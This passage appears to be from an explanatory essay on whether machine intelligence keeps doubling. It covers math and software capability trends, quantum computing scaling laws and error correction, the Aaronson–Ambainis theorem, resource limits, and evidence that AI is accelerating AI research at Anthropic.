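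Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude did better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Two companies with similar resources can therefore be several months apart in one subject and in the reverse order in another. If one underlying ability drives both curves, developers can still push one somewhat ahead of the other. But these gaps are small compared with the years of progress that both subjects have made together, and a recent model's ECI is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

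### Mathematics without written reasoning

Progress can differ as much within mathematics as between mathematics and software. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt tested how well models solve easy mathematics problems without writing any intermediate steps. He calculated their time horizons with METR's method, using a language model's estimates of how long the problems would take a typical AIME contestant. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and models' horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months.

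That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with 16-fold for contest mathematics with written reasoning. The two studies used different problems and human times, so the ratio between the rates is only approximate. But the slower rate is similar to the yearly doubling that the larger study of 43 benchmarks found for answers without written steps.

AI models have become better at what they can do in one step, but they have improved much faster at putting many steps together. This seems similar to arithmetic, where someone who can multiply two-digit numbers mentally can multiply much longer ones on paper, and better written methods may extend that range even if mental arithmetic hardly improves. A forecaster extending the "mathematics curve" has to choose whether to follow single steps or complete solutions. Progress on complete solutions depends partly on how long companies let a model work,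 so it could slow if longer runs became too expensive, even if the model kept improving at individual steps.

### Why mathematics may move faster

Developers can check mathematical answers automatically. A program can mark an AIME answer by comparing two numbers, and Lean can check a proof of any length. In reinforcement learning, a model can therefore attempt millions of problems without a person reading its work. Most problems also need only text, whereas a system that learns to drive needs cameras and a road, or a good enough simulator.

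Automatic checking also makes long searches worthwhile. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give it more than 99%. Lean can discard the failures. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the one good proof among thousands of plausible bad ones. Real attempts aren't independent, but the thousands of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could at least try many approaches at once.

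Parts of software have the same advantages. A program can test a competition entry against known answers or measure whether new code runs faster. Engineers who translate a program into another language can check whether the new version behaves like the original. There is no obvious reason for ability on tasks like these to improve more slowly than ability in mathematics, and METR found competitive programming in the same group as contest mathematics.

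Other software work is harder to specify. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, so mathematicians can check that the statement is the right one and leave the 17 million lines of proof to the computer. A full description of what a hospital's booking system should do might be nearly as long as the program, and the staff may not know what they want until they have tried a working version.

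Some mathematics is just as hard to check. No program can determine which question is worth ten years of work. Lean can confirm that the Riemann proof is correct, but it can't explain the main ideas to a student. If training has mainly improved AI models' performance on the checkable parts of both subjects, the software and mathematics curves could keep rising together while progress on the rest is much slower.

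## Growth in quantum computing and what it adds

Quantum computers have improved steadily since about 2018, and engineers have proposed several versions of Moore's law for them. These versions count different things, with doubling times from about four months to more than two years, and none measures learning. More quantum computing would make a few problems enormously easier, some moderately easier and many no easier, so its value to an intelligent system depends on the problems that system has to solve.

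### Interference and error correction

A qubit has one amplitude for 0 and another for 1, and squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of measuring that result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel as well as add, which physicists call interference. A common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a 0 into a state with amplitudes of 1/√2 for both results, so a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the machine applies the gate again before the measurement, the two routes to a final 1 have amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two routes to a final 0 both have amplitudes of 1/2, which add up to 1, so the result is always 0.

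Measuring n qubits gives only n bits, so a quantum computer can't try 2ⁿ answers at once and read off the best one. Its program has to make the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other, and people know how to do that only for certain problems.

Qubits are also fragile. On good machines, an operation on two qubits fails about once in a thousand times, which would ruin a calculation with millions of steps. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* explains how to correct these errors by spreading one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The data is spread out rather than copied for a majority vote because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Extra qubits check whether neighbouring ones still have the right relation to each other, without revealing the data.

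The extra qubits bring errors of their own, so this helps only if the parts are good enough. The usual formula is

logical error rate ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the error rate of the parts, p_th is a threshold, and d is the distance of the code, which rises with the number of physical qubits. If p is a tenth of the threshold, raising d by 2 makes the logical qubit ten times more reliable. If p is above the threshold, a bigger code makes it worse.

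In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of code on Helios, a Quantinuum machine that uses 98 charged atoms as qubits. Each run stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
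| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

They estimate that each step cut the error rate about 12-fold, but there were only three failures at distance 7, so the true rate there could easily be 3 or 9 per million. In a 2024 Google experiment that built one logical qubit from 101 physical ones, each step roughly halved the error rate. The next step on Helios would take 121 qubits, more than the machine has.

The runs in the table only stored data, and the researchers worked out the corrections afterwards. Lavasani and colleagues also performed operations on logical qubits, but only Clifford operations, a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Useful programs need other operations too, and those are harder to protect.

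Other groups have made similar progress. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that doubling a code from 10 qubits to 20, with two logical qubits in both, cut errors 4.5-fold on Helios. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) describes lower error rates with larger codes on a machine that uses uncharged atoms.

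Counting logical qubits would give a misleading curve because companies design them for different purposes. Quantinuum used 73 physical qubits to make one logical qubit, while Infleqtion used 80 atoms to make 30. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion's code can only detect errors. If users discard every run with an error, and errors appear in 5% of rounds, only 0.6% of runs survive 100 rounds.

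### Rose's law and quantum volume

Rose's law is the prediction that the number of physical qubits will double every year. Jurvetson (2020), in *Scaling Quantum Computing*, recalls that it came from Geordie Rose, the founder of D-Wave, who had one working qubit in 2003. Jurvetson, who had invested in D-Wave and sat on its board, named the law. Yearly doubling would have produced about 131,000 qubits by 2020, but D-Wave reached just over 5,000. The count had doubled every year for a decade and then every two years, or about every 18 months overall. D-Wave's 2025 machine, Advantage2, has only about 4,400 qubits because the company worked on better connections and longer-lasting qubits instead of a higher count.

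D-Wave's main machines let their qubits settle into a low-energy state that represents a good answer to an optimization problem. They can't run Shor's factoring method. Machines that can run it have far fewer qubits, and *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020) found that designs with more qubits tended to have higher error rates. Opinions Libres' *Is there a Moore’s law for quantum computing?* argues that this tradeoff between the number of qubits and their quality makes a simple exponential fit hard to justify.

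IBM designed quantum volume to reflect both the number and the quality of a machine's qubits. The machine runs random circuits on n qubits, each with n layers of operations on pairs of qubits. An ordinary computer calculates which half of the possible results should be more likely, and the machine passes if more than two thirds of its results fall in that half. A perfect machine would score about 85% and random guessing 50%. The quantum volume is 2ⁿ for the largest n at which the machine passes.

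In 2020 Quantinuum promised to raise its quantum volume tenfold a year for five years. Quantinuum (2025) reported in May that it had kept the promise, with a quantum volume of 2²³, or 8,388,608. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantinuum Achieves Highest‑Ever 33.5‑Million Quantum Volume* reports that it later rose fourfold. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's latest doubling time for software time horizons.

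Most of that speed comes from defining the measure as 2ⁿ. When 2ⁿ grows tenfold a year, n increases by only about 3.3 a year, which is linear growth. The circuits did become harder to run, because the number of two-qubit operations grows roughly with n². That number rose about 14-fold as n went from 6 in 2020 to 23, doubling every 16 months.

Quantum volume will also stop being measurable. An ordinary computer has to check the test results, and the work this takes roughly doubles with each extra qubit, so it can't check results from the machines people most want to build.

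### Neven's law

Hartmut Neven of Google proposed a much faster trend. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) reports that in December 2018 a laptop could reproduce a calculation by Google's best chip. By February the researchers were using a million processors to check an improved version. Neven concluded that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. Simulating n qubits takes about 2ⁿ numbers, so if n starts at one and doubles every year, the simulation needs about 2^(2^t) numbers after t years. That count grows from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years.

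The number of qubits has not grown that fast. Google's leading chip had 53 working qubits in 2019 and 105 in 2024, so the number roughly doubled in five years. If n rises by a fixed number each year, as it did in Quantinuum's quantum volume, the computation needed for simulation grows exponentially but not doubly exponentially.

In 2019, the computer scientist Andrew Childs raised another objection, that ordinary computers and their algorithms were also improving. He was right about the algorithms, as later work on a Google experiment showed. Google had announced that its 53-qubit chip took 200 seconds to draw random samples that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, trace how that estimate fell. Other researchers soon lowered it to two and a half days. Later methods drew the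 samples in days on a small cluster of graphics processors, then in hours, then in minutes, and finally in less time than the quantum chip, with better samples.

In 2026, ordinary computers again matched an experiment presented as evidence of quantum advantage. In July IBM and the University of Chicago announced that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes one of their experiments, which encoded a 64-qubit calculation in 76 physical qubits and discarded runs with visible errors. Qiu and colleagues matched it with eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, compared with IBM's 870. The samples from the graphics processors came from a state with a fidelity of at least 0.908, where 1 is perfect, while IBM could guarantee only 0.349. The graphics processors also took 21 minutes to match an earlier 70-qubit experiment,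 which the experimenters had estimated might take ordinary computers up to 10²⁵ seconds.

Ordinary computers may not always catch up. For circuits like the 70-qubit one, the method of Qiu and colleagues needs 32 times as much memory for every ten extra qubits, and they expect it to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits. But Neven's law compares a quantum computer with the best classical algorithm found so far, so a single paper can remove many years of apparent growth.

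Error correction offers a better route to doubly exponential growth. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher, models the lifetime of data in a simple code as L = Cλ^q, where q is the number of physical qubits, λ measures their quality and C is a constant. If q doubles every year, L grows doubly exponentially. Lifetimes in such experiments took nearly a decade to approach one second, then reached hours a year later. The simple code corrects only one of the two basic kinds of error, but lifetimes in codes that correct both follow a similar pattern, with slower growth. This growth depends on adding qubits without lowering their quality, which was also an unstated assumption behind Rose's law.

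### Distance from useful calculations

*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure closer to useful work. A machine's QUOPS score is the number of operations in the largest random circuit it can run accurately enough. The circuit's size must be between the square and the cube of its number of qubits, so that a machine can't score well with a circuit an ordinary computer could easily simulate. A separate speed figure accounts for the extra runs needed to compensate for errors.

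| Machine | Physical qubits | QUOPS score | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | 98 | 40 | 4.9 |

IBM's machine has the most qubits and the lowest score without error correction. Helios runs circuits seven times as large as Willow's but takes about 66,000 times as long to run them.

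Proctor and colleagues estimate from old quantum volume results that scores have doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size that protects much internet traffic, would take a score of about 250 million. At these rates, Quantinuum's Helios, which is about 17 doublings short, would take 24 years to get there, and IBM's machine, which is 20 doublings short, would take 42.

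Neither trend can continue for that long without error correction, because the error rate limits the score. A machine whose operations fail once in 10,000 can score at most about 5,000. Further growth depends on error correction, which currently lowers the score on Helios from 1,504 to 40. The Helios experiment used a simple code, and Proctor and colleagues calculate that 20 to 30 logical qubits made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical qubits could comfortably exceed 10,000. Some official plans project transformative machines in the early 2030s, which would require growth about four times as fast as the past trend.

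Such a change is plausible because error correction improves sharply once the components are good enough. In *Podcasts!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected machine would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, though such a machine might factor only a tiny number like 15.

### Exponential and quadratic speedups

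The benefit of a larger quantum computer depends heavily on the problem. Shor's factoring method needs about eight times as many steps when the number to be factored has twice as many digits. With the best known method for ordinary computers, doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about a billion times harder. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly, so the quantum speedup is not certain.

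Lov Grover's 1996 search method gives a much smaller speedup. Suppose one item in a trillion has some property, and the only way to find it is by testing items. An ordinary computer tests half a trillion on average. Grover's method starts by giving every item an amplitude of one millionth, because the squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1. Each step then uses interference to raise the right item's amplitude by about two millionths. After about 785,000 steps, a measurement almost certainly finds the right item. The number of steps grows with the square root of the number of items. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can do better.

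Slow hardware could easily cancel this advantage. An ordinary chip that tests a billion items a second would finish in about eight minutes, so a quantum computer would need to complete more than 1,600 search steps a second to be faster. Each step would take many operations, and Helios performs only about 300 operations a second. Dividing the list among a thousand ordinary chips would also make the search a thousand times faster, while dividing it among a thousand quantum computers would make it only about 32 times faster.

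### Quantum machine learning

To learn from ordinary data, a quantum computer also has to load it. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, so in principle they could hold a million numbers. But setting those amplitudes generally takes about a million operations, and an ordinary computer could read the whole dataset in that time. Special quantum memory could load the numbers faster, but its hardware would have to grow roughly in proportion to the data, and nobody has built it at a useful size. The answer also comes out as amplitudes, and reading all of them would take many runs.

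The quantum advantage can disappear even if the time needed to load the data is ignored. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum method for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. Ewin Tang set out to prove that no ordinary method could match it, but in 2018 found one that came close. Tang's method assumes that the ordinary computer has comparable access to the data and can pick entries at random with probabilities proportional to their squares.

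A simpler calculation shows why this access is so powerful. Suppose we want the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ for two long lists of numbers, x and y. We pick an entry i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares in x, and calculate ‖x‖² × yᵢ/xᵢ. Over many picks, the average of this number approaches the sum we want. The number of picks needed depends on the required accuracy and the two lists' sums of squares, not on the length of the lists. Tang and others used similar sampling to remove the exponential advantage of several other quantum methods, although some of the quantum versions may still be considerably faster.

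In another approach, which resembles training a neural network, an ordinary computer adjusts a quantum circuit's settings a little at a time to improve the result. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that random circuits of this kind have "barren plateaus", where changing a setting has almost no effect. The typical effect shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. With 50 qubits, distinguishing it from random variation could take about 2⁵⁰ measurements, or 36 years at a million measurements a second. Researchers can design circuits without plateaus, but ordinary computers can simulate many of those circuits.

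Quantum computers have a proven advantage in learning about quantum systems. In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022), Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues considered a learner who receives many copies of an unknown state of n qubits and must predict the results of many possible measurements. Some properties of a single copy are incompatible, as position and momentum are, so measuring one disturbs the other. But certain combinations of these properties across two copies are compatible, and a single joint measurement gives information about all of them. A learner who measures copies one at a time needs exponentially many as n grows, while one who stores two copies at a time in quantum memory and measures them together needs a number roughly proportional to n. Huang and colleagues demonstrated the advantage with up to 40 qubits on a Google chip, despite the chip's errors.

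In 2025 a team led from the Technical University of Denmark ran a similar experiment with light. The researchers used entangled beams to learn the noise pattern of a system of 100 light pulses in about 15 minutes. They estimated that the same equipment would have taken 20 million years without entanglement. Unlike Google's 10,000-year estimate, the exponential gap in these experiments doesn't depend on which algorithms people have found so far, because a better algorithm can't recover information that the measurements didn't collect.

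### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

A theorem proved in November 2026 limits how much quantum computers can help when the data are ordinary bits. It concerns the query model, which counts only how often an algorithm reads its input. Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, explains that researchers understand this model much better than the running time of real programs.

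Quantum computers can have an exponential advantage in the query model, but the known examples among yes-or-no problems depend on a promise, which is a guarantee about the input. Shor's method, for example, relies on a sequence that repeats. Only one in 2⁹⁹⁰ sequences of 1,000 bits repeats every 10 bits, so a random input almost never satisfies the promise. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* describes a 1998 proof that, without a promise, an ordinary algorithm never needs more than about the sixth power of the number of quantum queries. But the proof covers only quantum algorithms that answer reliably on every input. It left open the possibility that a quantum algorithm could have a huge advantage on typical inputs while failing on a few.

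Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that this can't happen. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. They conjectured that any such polynomial that varies much from input to input has an influential bit, meaning that flipping it noticeably changes the probability on average. An ordinary algorithm could then read that bit, work out the polynomial that remains, read its most influential bit, and continue until the probability hardly depends on the unread bits.

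*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a proof found by instances of an unreleased Anthropic model running in a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence. The proof checker Lean has confirmed it. The result implies that a classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm that makes T queries to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, using at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries.

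Doubling T multiplies this limit by only 256, whereas an exponential gap would eventually grow far faster. But the limit is already about 7 × 10³⁴ for 10 quantum queries with ε and δ both at 10%. An ordinary algorithm can always read the entire input, so the guarantee is useful only for inputs with more bits than the limit. The theorem therefore rules out exponential savings in queries for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, but allows speedups that matter in practice, including Grover's.

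The theorem is also consistent with Shor's method, because periodic inputs can all belong to the small fraction that the theorem excludes. Blanc and colleagues point out that the corresponding claim is false for search problems, where the algorithm has to produce an object instead of answering yes or no. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer, even when the input is random. The theorem also doesn't cover the learning experiments with quantum states, because they have no input bits to read.

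### Whether quantum intelligence has a trend of its own

Swan and dos Santos use "quantum intelligence" to mean learning and problem-solving at the quantum scale. The learning experiments provide the best case for treating it as a distinct ability. The lower limits on the number of copies of a quantum state apply to every strategy that measures one copy at a time, however intelligent the learner. A person or an AI without quantum memory could understand the theory perfectly and still need exponentially more experiments than a learner with it.

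The argument against counting this as intelligence is that a telescope has the same effect. No amount of intelligence would let an astronomer see Neptune's moons with the naked eye, but people don't call a telescope intelligent. In the 2022 experiment, people designed the joint measurement, and an ordinary program interpreted the results. The quantum hardware supplied information the program couldn't otherwise get.

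Ordinary AI may also learn a good deal about quantum physics without a quantum computer. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* discusses FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Nobody fully understands how its electrons behave. An advanced but ordinary AI model might predict their behaviour if it had enough accurate examples, but quantum computers may be the only practical source of those examples.

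The hardware explanation fits the present evidence better because it accounts for everything quantum computers have done so far, including the learning experiments, without assuming a new kind of intelligence. It would fit less well if a quantum machine learned something that people and ordinary AI couldn't explain how to learn, or if it chose its own experiments and improved with practice because of its quantum parts.

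Quantum hardware has measurable trends, but learning with it doesn't have one yet. The 2022 and 2025 experiments used different tasks and equipment, so their results can't be plotted on the same curve. Researchers could start a trend line by fixing a set of quantum learning tasks and recording each year the largest system that a machine can learn about with a given number of experiments. The number of experiments saved would be a less informative measure because it grows exponentially with the size of the system. Like quantum volume, it would rise exponentially even if the machines gained only a few usable qubits each year.

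Progress in quantum hardware may also come to depend on ordinary AI. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks to identify errors in their logical qubits. The networks cut errors 7- to 8-fold per step, compared with 12-fold for a slower conventional program, but they were fast enough to correct errors during a calculation. If networks like these become standard, better AI will make quantum computers more reliable, and the quantum curve will partly reflect progress in software.

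## The argument that intelligence will keep doubling

The argument that machine intelligence will keep doubling is mostly about ordinary computers, because quantum computers haven't contributed to the trends in software and mathematics. It has four premises:

1. The inputs to AI, such as computing power, grow exponentially.
2. Capability rises predictably with those inputs.
3. Capability is close enough to one quantity for a single curve to describe it.
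4. The growth will continue.

The strongest evidence is for exponential growth in the inputs, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. But even if all four premises are true, they don't imply that intelligence doubles. On Ho and colleagues' scale, exponential growth in computing raises capability by equal steps. We would also need a ratio scale for intelligence to call that doubling.

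Many forecasts depend on only some of the premises. An analyst predicting how much computing power companies will buy in 2030 has to assume only that purchases keep growing. Someone who extends METR's line to predict when models will complete month-long software tasks assumes that the line will continue, but doesn't need to know what drives it or whether software ability is part of a general ability. If the forecaster bases the date on growth in computing power instead, the link between computing and ability has to hold too. A claim that AI will outdo human experts in every field by 2030 usually relies on all four premises, because it extends trends measured in a few subjects to all the others.

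### Proportionate gains and diminishing returns

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the assumption behind this argument the proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, they get better at creating intelligent systems by at least the same proportion.

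If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers took this possibility seriously but thought sustained gains plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Chalmers also granted that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

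David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that the Turing example is "local rather than global". Computing was a new field with plenty of easy discoveries left, so gains may have been more than proportionate then but not now. Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into that research.

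The chip figures support Thorstad on diminishing returns, but they also show that a Moore's-law curve can continue despite them for as long as people add resources quickly enough. Research effort had to grow by only about 7% a year to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years. Chalmers's thesis is more relevant to the claim that AI could keep the growth going by itself.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance, citing research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoirs. He points out that if intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. This is a good objection to treating computing power as intelligence. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. If a chess program's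 Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of beating any given opponent grow exponentially. In 2024, Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially. METR published one, the time horizon, the following year, though nobody knows whether capability is proportional to the time horizon or to its logarithm.

### Kelly's and Chollet's objections to a single scale

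Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale, and that different minds are strong in different dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. If Kelly is right, mice, people and machines can't be ranked from least to most intelligent, and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

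In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, also from 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular kinds of problems, and that a brain achieves little without a suitable body, culture and tools. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Thorstad mentions this definition as one way to make intelligence measurable. By this definition, a program that learns a game in ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if they end up playing equally well. A company could therefore spend ten times as much on training and get much higher scores from a model that is no more intelligent.

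One reply is that broad improvement is enough for many conclusions. If a new model is better than the old one at programming, translation and diagnosis, a hospital doesn't need a single scale to decide which to use. Chalmers restated his argument without the word "intelligence". He argued that it requires only an ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities would then improve too if they were correlated with programming, or with the ability to build systems that have them.

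In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar point about recent models. He calls GPT-6 narrow because it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. But it is still far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. Methods developed for one task also spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

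This reply is a good reason to expect the next model to be more useful for most office work. It is a weaker reason to expect similar progress in an ability that nobody has measured, such as running a company, because correlations between existing tests don't show that this ability will improve at the same rate. Hu and colleagues found that training a small model in mathematics or programming did little for its performance in law, finance or medicine.

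### Money, chips, energy and data

The computing power of AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If the price of a calculation falls 1.4-fold a year, as it would with a halving every two years, spending has to grow about 1.8-fold a year to sustain that growth. At that rate, an industry spending $1 trillion a year would be spending roughly $120 trillion, the current output of the world economy, after a little over eight years. The present growth in computing therefore can't last much beyond the early 2030s unless chips get cheaper much faster or the economy grows at an unprecedented rate.

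Debt could become a problem sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected total investment in AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. They discussed whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that don't benefit from AI.

Factories and power stations also take time to build. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that nobody can make mining, construction and power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight. If the energy used per calculation, like its cost, falls 1.4-fold a year, demand for electricity grows 1.8-fold a year, or more than 300-fold in a decade.

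Progress can continue when one input stalls, because others may compensate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very unsure of this, but if they were right, capability kept rising for a year without substantially larger runs. They also expected growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers to slow, and progress to slow with it unless AI took over more of the research.

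Data may limit progress less than the supply of human writing suggests. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs did to progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering out poor text and generating artificial text, neither of which requires more human writing. But filtering seems likely to bring diminishing returns, since a developer who has already removed most of the bad text has little left to remove.

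### Whether reasoning models were a one-time gain

Progress sped up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, and it may slow again once they have fully exploited the method. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased the computation for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this only because they had used so little reinforcement learning before. Once it makes up half the cost, increasing it tenfold makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Longer reasoning also costs more every time someone uses the model.

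A year later, the slowdown hadn't happened. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score in September matched Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models almost exactly. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning training gave only a brief jump. Ord's argument about cost could still be right, because companies have been raising their spending quickly and can delay a slowdown for as long as they keep doing so.

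### AI systems that do AI research

AI might also sustain the growth by doing the research itself. Suppose researchers take a year to double the efficiency of their software, so that it gets the same results with half the computing power. The improved AI makes research f times as fast, but the next doubling takes g times as much work because the easy ideas have already been found. That doubling takes g/f years. If f and g stay the same, each later doubling takes g/f times as long as the one before.

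| Research speed (f) | Work needed (g) | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 |

With f = 2 and g = 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after four years, so something would have to change before then. When f and g are equal, efficiency follows an ordinary Moore's-law curve. Chalmers's thesis in effect expects a high f, while Thorstad's fishing-pond analogy is a reason to expect a high g.

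METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure how much AI was speeding up research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

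The doubling is far from certain. It relies partly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that measure had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace, while the acceleration shows up once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

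If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more, and Cotra estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from growth in computing power as well as better software, so software progress must be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each, and tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because ideas are getting harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

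The result depends heavily on the exponent that represents how much computing matters. With the exponent of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from research payrolls, tripling output takes four times the labour. With an exponent of 0.8, which might suit a company that spends far more on chips than on salaries, it takes 243 times the labour. The staff's own estimate doesn't depend on this formula, but people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

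Patel thinks AI research will soon follow mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that computers can check much of AI research, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

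Cindy Wu, who replied to Patel on social media, objected that most of the work is deciding what to measure. METR's November tests give this objection some support. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models to be useful. Patel answers that researchers already have good general measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

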